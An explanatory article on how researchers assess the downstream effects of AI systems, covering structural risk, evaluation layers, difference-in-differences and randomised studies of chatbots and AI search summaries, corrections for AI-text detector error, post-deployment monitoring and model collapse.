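# Assessing the downstream effects of AI systems on markets, datasets, institutions and society

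## What is a downstream effect of an AI system?

A downstream effect of an AI system is a change that the system's deployment causes for people or things beyond the user and the immediate task, often through other people's reactions. For example, US federal agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and invite public comments before making it final. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot to write a comment on one proposal. Every comment is polite and accurate, and none breaks a rule of the agency or of the company that runs the chatbot. At two minutes per comment, one person would need about 17 years of full-time work to read them all. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee et al., 2026) uses nearly this case to explain how harmless outputs can overwhelm an institution.

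A million public comments is a lot. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted an average of 1.52 million published comments a year between 2016 and 2025 across all rulemaking on the US government's shared comment site, and a single proposal rarely draws 100,000. The law does not require officials to weigh the volume of comments. What counts is the substance of each distinct argument, so officials can't simply tally comments as votes, and someone has to find the arguments among them.

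Each comment involves several parties. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model and made it available. The *deployer* puts the model to use in a product, service or decision, and here might be a campaign platform that turns a supporter's click into a letter. The supporter is the *user*. The agency's staff are *third parties* because the system affects them even though they neither supply nor use it. A small business owner whose sound objection goes unread is also a third party.

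There are often more links than these. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a customer-service chatbot for which one organisation supplies the model, another hosts it, and a client company adds filters and its own product knowledge. The user's conversations then personalise it further. Each party controls its own part and usually sees little of the rest. The *AI supply chain* is the whole set of linked organisations and components, from training data to final application.

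In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. Here, the user gets a letter and the deployer and developer get paid, but the agency has to read the letter. A *pecuniary externality* works only through prices or demand, as when a better product takes a rival's customers, and people disagree about whether it counts as harm.

Any claim that AI caused an effect also needs a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened without the system or release. For example, a flood of public comments might have arrived without AI. Before chatbots, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 20 million comments on its proposals about net neutrality (whether internet providers must treat all traffic alike), and Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot farm. The AI system's effect is the difference between what happened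 and what would have happened without it. If the effect is a harm, that difference is the *marginal risk* of the release.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI risk have long divided it into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended (a self-driving car misreads the road), and misuse, where a person intends the harm (a fraudster clones a voice). Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out harms that involve neither a malfunction nor bad intent. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. On one reading of the war's origins, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables pushed governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so made the war more likely and larger. The trains ran as designed, but they changed the situation in which ministers and generals had to decide.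 Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the term "structural perspective" for an approach to risk that considers such changes.

They separate the three perspectives by asking what would happen if one agent behaved differently. If the fraudster lost access to the tool, or the car's engineers took more care, the chance of harm would drop a good deal. In a structural case, it would stay roughly the same. They compare a structural case to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The million comments are a structural case because the agency would still have 999,999 to read if any one sender had not written.

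Dafoe later co-wrote a stricter definition with colleagues at Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines structural risks as those that arise from dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, how well it does what people intend) or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. Under this definition, whether the flood of comments is a structural risk depends on how many chatbots can write decent comments. If only one can, its developer could stop the flood alone, but if ten can, the senders would switch to another chatbot.

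The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks much as the 2019 scheme does. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) summarises the groups as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last including disruption to jobs and concentration of power. The report uses *systemic risk* broadly to mean a risk to a whole system and not only to its parts. In EU law, the term refers more narrowly to large-scale harm tied to the most capable general-purpose models.

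"Downstream" can apply to harms in any of these categories, because it describes where a harm lands, while "accident" and "misuse" describe how it begins. Real cases tend to mix the categories. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

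The real case closest to the million comments is just as mixed. The Los Angeles Times, in a report carried by GovTech, reviewed records that tie more than 20,000 comments against a Southern California clean-air proposal to CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform. According to a campaigners' statement in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney* (2026), the agency's staff contacted a sample of the senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency. If many names were false, this was misuse. If most senders chose to send the comments and agreed with them, the case is much closer to a million honest comments. Three denials are too few to tell which happened, and the staff had the same number of emails to read either way.

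### Five routes

Most of the downstream effects that researchers discuss spread through five routes, though this grouping is a convenience and not an established taxonomy.

1. Production becomes cheap and volume rises. An office that could answer every records request while each took an hour to write now gets more than its staff can read.
2. Demand moves away from an older source. A programmer who asks a chatbot no longer posts the question on a public question-and-answer site, so the next person with the same problem finds nothing there.
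3. Outputs return as inputs. Police record more crime where a prediction system sends them, and those records then train the system to send still more police to the same streets.
4. Many users depend on one model. If most large employers screen applicants with the same model, an applicant whom it misjudges loses all of those jobs at once.
5. Others change their rules, prices or safeguards in response. A swamped agency may introduce a more complicated form or a paid priority channel, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect to favour people who can clear such hurdles.

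Public question-and-answer sites and Wikipedia are *shared knowledge sources*, open bodies of knowledge that many people maintain and many rely on. The hiring example is a case of *monoculture*, in which many organisations rely on the same or similar models and their errors coincide. The policing example comes from Ensign and colleagues (2018), and Großmann (2026) retells it in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. The feedback loop can keep reinforcing itself even if the police record crime accurately, because they record it only in the places they go.

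One effect often sets off another. If chatbots make public comments easier to write, an agency may receive more of them and add a barrier to commenting, which then keeps out a resident who never used a chatbot. Benefits spread in the same ways. Easier drafting can let someone with little time or limited written English send an agency a substantive objection for the first time.

### Three layers of evaluation

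A *safety assessment* is a structured process for finding, estimating and judging a system's risks before and after release. How much of the comment case an assessment could detect depends on where the assessors look. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, distinguishes three layers of evaluation and uses misinformation to explain them.

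At the capability layer, testers examine the system and its parts in isolation. They can measure how often a model produces false statements, but not whether anybody believes them. That depends on who is using the system, for what, and whether the product labels its output as synthetic. At the human interaction layer, researchers examine these factors by studying people using the system, in experiments or in real workplaces such as hospitals. They still learn little about what happens when millions of people use it. The systemic impact layer covers the institutions, economies and natural environments around the system. For misinformation, this includes whether public trust in shared media falls, which depends partly on whether fact-checkers and other authoritative sources exist. Some harms are too small to detect in any one user and can be seen only at this layer.

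Assessors can work on all three layers at once, and a finding in one may foreshadow a finding in another, as when a product that works worse for some groups of users later leaves those groups worse off. Systemic impacts are the hardest to assess before release, when the main evidence comes from forecasts and comparable older technologies. The paper proposing the framework found few evaluations beyond the capability layer as of late 2023. It uses "externalities" for unintended effects on the person who uses a system or sees its output, whereas economists use the word for effects on people outside the transaction.

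In the example of the million comments, a capability test shows that the model writes accurate, civil prose, and a user study shows that residents are pleased with their letters and that the letters say what they meant. The problem only shows up in a study of the agency.

### Why safe answers do not add up to a safe total

Most safety methods work on one answer at a time. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) describes them as "pointwise" because they govern how one instance of a model responds to one input. If people use a model to write comments to an agency, every comment could pass these checks and we still wouldn't know the agency's workload. That workload is the number of comments multiplied by the time each takes to read, and checking comments individually doesn't measure how many there are.

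Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues build their definition on this gap. They are concerned with risks to a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and to act on them through accountable institutions. They attribute the failure to patterns of deployment, not to any one response. They also argue that officials could misjudge public opinion even if the agency could read every comment and verify that each came from a real person. Officials have long taken length, polish and careful argument as rough signs that the writer knew and cared about the subject. Once everyone can have AI write their comments, those signs no longer reflect effort.

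An AI system can cause harm even when each of its outputs is reasonable. For example, a careers adviser built on a model might suggest nursing to most women and engineering to most men with the same grades. Each suggestion is reasonable, but the proportions are harmful. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) presents a way of combining several models that provably protects against a set number of unsafe ones. Its stated limitations include this kind of harm, because no list of unsafe outputs can represent it.

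This problem also arises inside a single product. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee writing "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. One component fetches the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another, an outside classification service, labels the case a mental health crisis. The model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and a passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Someone who tested only the model would miss the error, because its reply was considerate given the information it received.

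Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, argues more generally that alignment must be established separately at each level. Aligned agents can form a harmful group, and an aligned group can still do damage once it meets people, institutions and shifting incentives. Experiments support the first claim. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, using models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The organisations met business goals better but scored worse on ethics. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order in which agents speak can change a group's decision even when the models and prompts stay the same.

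Großmann concedes that none of the experiments he cites began with agents known to be perfectly aligned. They show that present safety training does not reliably carry over to groups, which is a weaker claim than his. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) fills this gap in theory by proving that agents provably safe on their own can behave unsafely together, but it does not establish how often this happens. To extend his argument from groups of agents to society, Großmann relies mostly on examples such as the policing loop and on reasoning about complex systems. That reasoning seems sound, but it only rules out a guarantee of safety and leaves open how much harm to expect.

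### What a test of the model can still do

A developer can fairly reply that the model is still the cheapest place to stop many harms. Many products use the same model, so a fix before release reaches every deployer, while agencies, schools and courts would each have to build their own defence. This argument does not rest on a cost comparison. In January 2024, calls using a synthetic imitation of President Biden's voice urged an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that a model that refuses to produce deceptive impersonations prevents such blatant attacks. Großmann, despite the title of his paper, calls alignment an important form of risk control.

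Shah and colleagues propose defences against misuse and misalignment that begin with the model and add monitoring and access controls around it. They exclude structural risks, arguing that each tends to need its own approach and that a developer often cannot create the necessary norms or institutions.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort seven ways AI can weaken institutions by how alignment affects each. Three, including the flooding of agencies, persist however well developers align their models. Another three are partly side effects of alignment itself, as when training for safe and agreeable answers narrows the range of ideas that models express. Better training can soften these. The seventh is officials' inability to audit decisions made with AI, and more faithful explanations from models would directly help with this. The sorting is one research group's judgement, and the group chose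 the seven to illustrate its argument, so the proportions mean little. It is still useful because it suggests that the value of a model-level test depends on the harm.

Having a model refuse to draft the million comments would have almost no value, because it would also turn away the resident who needs help writing one, and another developer's model would draft the comments anyway. The platform that sends the comments is better placed to intervene because it can count them and check that each named sender agreed.

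## How can an indirect effect be measured?

To measure an effect of an AI system, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the system, which nobody can observe. If an online forum loses a third of its posts in the year after a chatbot comes out, it may have been shrinking anyway, or a rival site may have opened that spring. Researchers therefore estimate what would have happened using a similar group, an earlier period or random assignment, and their result can be no more accurate than that estimate. Downstream effects are harder to measure than most because a comparison group should be unaffected by the AI system, and these effects can spread to the groups researchers would use for comparison.

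### Comparing exposed and less exposed groups

The usual method is *difference in differences*, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. Suppose a programming forum, where a chatbot can answer most of the questions, falls from 100 posts a day to 70. Over the same months, a knitting forum, where members mostly share photos of their work, falls from 100 to 90. The knitting forum's loss of 10 is an estimate of what the programming forum would have lost anyway. Subtracting it from the programming forum's loss of 30 gives an estimated loss of 20 posts a day due to AI.

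The subtraction is correct only if AI did not affect the knitting forum. Suppose 5 of that forum's 10 lost posts were also due to AI, because some knitters now ask a chatbot to explain a pattern. Without AI the knitting forum would have fallen only to 95, and so would the programming forum, so the programming forum's true loss is 25. The subtraction can also overstate the loss. If 5 programmers a day left their own forum and started posting on the knitting one, the knitting forum would have fallen to 85 without them, and the true loss is 15. This kind of error probably becomes more common as more people use AI, because groups that it has not reached get harder to find.

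The method also assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. The study compared several types of Reddit community with 90 hobby communities, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In six "curiosity" communities, where people ask casual questions for fun, posts fell 18.3% relative to the hobby groups, a result that chance alone would rarely produce. Ibrahim and Zaki then reran the analysis at 66 pretend launch dates, all before ChatGPT existed. The curiosity communities showed an average fall of about 18% at those dates too, because they had been shrinking at that rate for years.

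This check, called a placebo test, takes little work, and more researchers should run it. Ibrahim and Zaki list five earlier estimates of ChatGPT's effect on online help-seeking, which range from a 25% fall to no fall, and argue that drift between groups is large enough to produce any of them. Their argument doesn't prove that the earlier estimates are wrong, since several of them concern other platforms.

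Null results need the same scrutiny. For communities that give practical advice, Ibrahim and Zaki found no decline and ruled out any fall larger than 3.4%. The placebo estimates for this group average close to zero, the correct value, but estimates for single placebo dates ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. The 3.4% bound is therefore probably tighter than the method can support.

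### Natural experiments

Sometimes an outside event switches a technology on or off for some people and not for others, which economists call a natural experiment. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, by comparing users in Italy with those in nearby countries.

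Kreitmeir and Raschky reached two rather different answers. The first version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), tracked over 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT. The study measured output as the chance that a user published a "release", a finished version of a program for others to download. Only about 2.4% of these users did so on a given day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no reliable change.

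Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that finding in the final version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and measured output more broadly over four working days. Less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two business days without ChatGPT, while experienced users did slightly worse on routine tasks. The main result for the same ban changed from a large loss to a small gain for some users because the sample and the measure of output were different.

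The ban was also incomplete. Both versions of the study found signs that Italians used tools to get around it, and GitHub's own coding assistant and rival chatbots still worked, so the study measured the effect of a partial, brief ban. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same ban, compared Italy with France and Portugal and cautions that users in the three countries may differ in ways that bias the estimate. A few days is long enough to see whether programmers write less code, but far too short for a forum to lose its users or an employer to change how it hires. The evidence is also dated, because both the tools and the way people use them have changed a great deal since 2023.

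A stronger recent example concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results. Google made them standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't introduce them in the European Union until early 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to measure their effect on search traffic to Wikipedia. The study pairs English articles with German or French articles on the same subject, 499,927 pairs for German and 530,873 for French, and follows them from December 2023 to December 2024. It treats the English edition as the exposed one because about 40% of that edition's traffic comes from the United States. After the launch, monthly visits from search engines to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German articles and by 4.82% relative to the French ones.

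Pairing articles controls for changes that affect both equally. If interest in volcanoes rises everywhere after an eruption, both articles on volcanoes gain readers and the comparison cancels the rise. A placebo test that used March 2024 as the launch date found no significant effect. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also tested how far the parallel-trends assumption could fail before the result no longer held. The fall remains with a departure from parallel trends of up to 40% of the largest swing before the launch in the German comparison and 35% in the French one, which gives the result some protection but not a wide margin.

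The figure of about 5% also averages over many people who never saw an AI Overview. If the whole fall came from American readers, their visits would have dropped by about 12 to 14%. Google showed AI Overviews for only some American searches, so the effect on searches that showed one was probably larger still.

The estimate still depends heavily on the comparison group. When Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used Japanese articles instead, over a shorter period, the estimated fall was 16.53%. They treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, since the Japanese edition's audience is very different. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) found an effect of the opposite sign on Reddit. It compared communities that AI Overviews can cite with adult-content communities that Google's rules exclude, and daily comments in the first group rose by 12.0%.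 Both results can be true, because comments and visits measure different things, and a site that the summaries cite often may gain from them while another loses.

Companies create similar opportunities to measure effects when they release a feature in stages. Change.org, a petition site, gave its AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) uses that delay to measure the effect of having access to the tool, whether or not a petitioner used it, following an analysis plan that the researchers registered in advance. Comparing petitioners who used the tool with those who didn't could mislead, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

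When a release was not staggered, researchers can study sudden changes in the technology itself. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) examined more than 13 million reviews on Trustpilot, a site for rating businesses. They compared verified and unverified reviews around the times when AI models abruptly became cheaper or more capable, and found short bursts of reviewing after these changes. This method is useful for studying conduct that people hide, such as faking reviews, but it can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that prompts unverified reviews at the same moment.

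### Randomised trials

Random assignment removes most of the worry about drift. If a coin toss decides who gets a technology, the two groups should differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

Agarwal and Sen ran such a trial on AI Overviews, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). In early 2026 they recruited 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid the AI summaries and moved the other results up to fill the space, and most of these users did not notice. On searches that triggered a summary, users who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for users whose summary was hidden, so the summaries cut clicks by about 38%. On searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as they should if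 the trial worked. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a later account by Agarwal and Sen, puts the cut at 39.8%. The two groups were equally satisfied with their searches.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) is an observational study. It reports that, in people's browsing records, users clicked a result on 8% of pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of pages without one. The study rightly makes no causal claim, because Google decides which searches get a summary, and someone who types a factual question may have been less likely to click than someone shopping for shoes. The trial instead compares the same kinds of search with and without a summary.

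The trial's 38% and Wikipedia's 5% are consistent. The 38% applies only to searches that triggered a summary, 42% of the total. Over all searches, users who saw the normal page made 0.52 outside clicks per search, about 19% fewer than the 0.64 made by the others. The Wikipedia estimate spreads the effect across every search engine and every country that reads English, at a time when AI Overviews were new. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should say what it is a percentage of.

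A trial like this one measures what users do, but not how websites respond. With about a thousand volunteers spread across the web, no publisher lost enough readers to cut staff or put its articles behind a paywall, and no volunteer found fewer articles as a result. If publishers do react in these ways, it is because millions of people see the summaries at once. The effects would reach both groups in the trial equally, so comparing the groups would not reveal them.

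This relies on an assumption that statisticians call no interference, which means that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) distinguishes two ways the assumption can fail: social spillovers, where a person's behaviour influences the people they are connected to, and competitive spillovers, where helping one participant in a market affects its rivals. Downstream effects are very often one or the other. In the case of the agency with a million public comments, a trial could give half the commenters a chatbot and show that they write faster and better. But it could not show how the chatbot affects the agency, because both halves write to the same agency and there is no second agency with a normal inbox to compare it with.

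Competitive spillovers can make a useless tool look valuable. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and researchers give 50 of them an AI tool that polishes applications. Six of the jobs go to people with the tool and four to people without it, so the tool appears to raise an applicant's chances by half, from 8% to 12%. But if all 100 applicants had the tool, there would still be only ten jobs, and their average chance would be 10%, the same as if nobody had it.

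A trial can measure indirect effects by varying the share of people treated in each market. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested job placement help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned the share of job seekers who would get help in each of 235 local labour markets (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose the individuals. This let them compare unhelped people in markets where many of their rivals got help with people in markets where nobody did. After eight months, people in the programme were more likely to have a stable job. An ordinary trial would have counted this as a success, but the gains faded, and some came at the expense of job seekers who had missed out. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the net benefit was very small.

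Researchers have also found spillovers around AI tools. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs, after it gave paying members on certain plans a tool that writes cover letters. Workers with access became 5.2% more likely to hear back from an employer, though this result was fragile. In a larger change, the link between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the worker heard back weakened by 52%, and it also weakened for letters written without the tool. Employers could no longer tell which matching letters had taken effort. Comparing workers with and without access could not have detected this loss because it affected both groups. Cui and colleagues found it by comparing the whole site before and after the tool was introduced, but that comparison may also pick up the effects of other changes, such as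 the release a month earlier of GPT-4, a much stronger general model than its predecessor.

Interference between people can bias a trial's estimate in either direction. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that trials which randomise individuals on social media tend to understate collective effects, so some near-zero findings may be artefacts. That is plausible where a treatment's influence spreads to untreated friends and makes the groups more alike. In the French trial, however, spillover made the programme look better than it was. *On the Foundations of the Design-Based Approach* (2025) makes the safer claim that, when people affect one another, an effect measured with one share of people treated need not hold with another share, including when everyone is treated.

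Researchers can measure spillovers by randomising whole groups, such as towns, labour markets or networks of friends, so that the spillovers stay inside each group. This leaves fewer units to compare. A trial with ten towns gives much noisier results than one with a thousand volunteers, and for effects on a national newspaper market or the content of the web, there may be only one unit.

### Estimating how much text is AI-written

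Many claims about downstream effects depend on knowing how much of something AI wrote, whether product reviews, scientific papers or web pages. Researchers usually run a detector, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written, over a large sample. The share that it flags is not the answer, because the detector flags some human text and misses some AI text. If its error rates are known, a simple correction follows:

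true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of AI texts that it flags. The flagged texts include both kinds, so the flagged share equals the detection rate times the true share of AI texts, plus the false-positive rate times the share of human texts. Solving for the true share of AI texts gives the formula, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests.

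If a detector with a 2% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate flags 12% of a journal's submissions, the true share of AI-written submissions is 0.10 ÷ 0.88, or 11.4%, close to the raw figure. If it flags 3%, the true share is 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or 1.1%, and about two thirds of the flagged submissions are human-written.

Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate have little effect on the estimated share of AI text when AI text is common, but can make the estimate useless when it is rare. If the detector's true false-positive rate were 3%, the estimate would fall only to 10.3% in the 12% case, but to zero in the 3% case. At 4%, the estimate in the 3% case would be negative, a sign that the assumed error rates can't be right for that sample.

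Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) give a medical example of the same problem in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%. But the false-positive rate came from testing only 32 uninfected people, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. They think the biggest obstacle to using the correction is the lack of error rates that apply to the sample being studied.

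An AI-text detector's error rate on one group of writers is a poor guide to its error rate on another. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test by Liang and colleagues of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, but only 11.6% after an AI system had revised them. Several of today's detectors do far better, but the same caution applies to their error rates.

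Text written before ChatGPT can be used to measure how much AI-text detectors err on a particular kind of writing. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran two detection methods on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022. One flagged none of them. The other, which estimates the AI share of a whole collection from its adjectives, gave 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, though the true share was about zero for both. Without a separate correction for each type, review papers would have wrongly appeared to rely on AI far more than other papers.

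The estimate also depends on how "AI-written" is defined. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports the same kind of check on old application essays. Two commercial detectors made few mistakes when only the label "AI" counted. One detector's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the label "mixed" and less confident verdicts also counted. Human text with a little AI editing is the hardest to classify and may also be the most common case.

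A third option is to average the detector's scores over many texts instead of labelling each one. Ibrahim and Zaki averaged the raw scores for each community and compared the change over time with the change in hobby groups. If the detector consistently scores some writers' text as too AI-like, that bias cancels when the two periods are compared, unless the mix of writers changes. They also tested the detector on text from four AI models. It could recognise AI-written posts, but it reliably recognised comments from only one of the four models.

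The most thorough application so far, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers the web as a whole, using a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026. It lets the error rates vary with the language, length and type of site, and uses old pages to estimate the false positive rate. One detector caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English, so the study applies it only to English pages. The paper estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Almost no page can have been AI-written in 2019, but the corrected estimates for that year still range from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how central a site is in the web's network of links. A few percentage points of error probably remain in some groups.

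Even a perfect count of these pages would not measure AI's effect. A bakery that used AI to tidy up its opening hours adds as much to the 24% as a page from a site that churns out thousands of articles. The figure also does not show how many of those pages people would have written without AI, which is needed to measure the effect.

### Usage records, incident reports and monitoring

The companies that run AI systems know a good deal about how people use them. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts information about released AI systems into three kinds. Integration data cover which businesses and sectors build on a model, and how heavily. Application data cover what people do with a product, such as screening CVs. Impact and incident data cover how the systems affect people and society.

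Different parties hold different kinds of data. The company that hosts a model can count requests by customer, sector and region. The company behind an application receives its users' conversations, but those users expect privacy. When a developer lets anyone download a model, people can run it on their own machines, so nobody has a full count of its use. Some developers publish usage summaries, but they choose what to include. Stein and colleagues note that companies have little incentive to share such data, and that competitors could use figures by sector to find gaps in the market. Most impact data are outside the AI industry, with the people affected.

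Published usage figures are also hard to compare. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) reports that 31.1% of Google queries led to a visit to another website, against 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. Other published figures count clicks per query, pages with at least one click, or visits per person, and these measures do not convert neatly into one another. Even the paired Google and ChatGPT figures do not show how many of the ChatGPT sessions would otherwise have been Google searches, which is what matters most for publishers.

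Usage data doesn't measure downstream impact because it records only what users do with the system. A host's records might show a million sessions spent drafting public comments, but not how many people sent their comment, how long the agency took to read them, or which objection the staff missed. On Freelancer.com, an AI tool wrote 16.8% of cover letters, but employers' trust in tailored letters also fell for those written without it. The usage log alone would therefore understate the tool's effect on the market.

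Incident databases start with the harm, collecting reports of cases where an AI system hurt someone or nearly did. According to Stein and colleagues, most existing databases come from civil society groups and draw on public channels. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends an adverse event reporting system, similar to those for medical complications and faulty equipment, in which certain parties must report and others may. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes differences in how schemes define, monitor and report incidents, so counts from two databases may not refer to the same thing.

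Incident reports can prove that a kind of harm occurs and lead investigators to the cause, but they can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many uses went well or how many harms went unreported. A rising count may mean more harm, more AI use or more journalists covering it. Slow, thinly spread effects are unlikely to be reported as incidents. A pedestrian's death under a test car has a date and a victim, but Wikipedia's loss of a twentieth of its visitors from search had neither, and researchers had to compare a million paired articles to detect it.

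Post-deployment monitoring means watching a system after release and comparing what happens with what the developer expected. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), both the US standards agency's risk profile for generative AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models call for it. The EU's AI Act also requires it for high-risk systems, along with reports of serious incidents (*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, 2026). Stein and colleagues argue that monitoring is most useful when it combines different kinds of data. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration as a model. It links data on a drug's effects across the population with observations by individual doctors, and can then add a warning or withdraw the product.

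Joining hosts' data with agencies' data would supply a good measure of exposure, which the comparison methods usually lack. Suppose hosts reported how heavily people in each region use AI to draft letters, and agencies in each region reported how many letters they receive and how long replies take. Researchers could then compare changes in letter volumes and reply times between heavy-use and light-use regions. They would still need placebo dates, because letter volumes may already have been rising in the regions that take up AI fastest.

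## What do AI systems do to datasets and shared knowledge sources?

Developers train language models largely on text that other people put on the web, and using those models now changes that text. People publish what the models write, and some of it ends up in the training data for later models. They also ask models questions they used to ask on public forums. Some site owners have responded by blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk.

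### Training on a model's own output

Suppose the heights of a town's adults follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, which is fully defined by its mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). A very simple generative model calculates the mean and variance of 100 people's heights, then generates new heights from a bell curve with those values. The next model learns only from 100 of these generated heights, and each later model learns only from 100 heights generated by the one before it.

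Each generation loses a little variance. The calculated mean comes from the same 100 heights, so it sits slightly closer to them than the true mean does, and the distances come out slightly too small. With n heights, the expected variance is only (1 − 1/n) of the variance of the curve that produced them. For n = 100, each generation keeps 99%, so after 100 generations the expected share left is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

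If the variance in height fell to 37% of its original value and the mean stayed the same, heights extreme enough to occur in one person in 22 would instead occur in about one in 1,000.

Statisticians normally correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance constant. But in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved that even with this correction, the variance in any single run shrinks to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degeneration *model collapse*.

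The speed of model collapse depends heavily on the amount of data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, found that a Gaussian trained on n samples per generation takes roughly n generations to collapse. They also showed that when each generation learns word frequencies only from its predecessor's output, a word that occurred λ times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−λ/k) chance of surviving k generations. Rare words therefore tend to disappear first. After 100 generations, a word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to remain, while a word that occurred ten times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance of surviving.

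Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They scored each model by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 when the training data included none of the original text, but the models got only slightly worse when a random 10% of it was mixed in each time.

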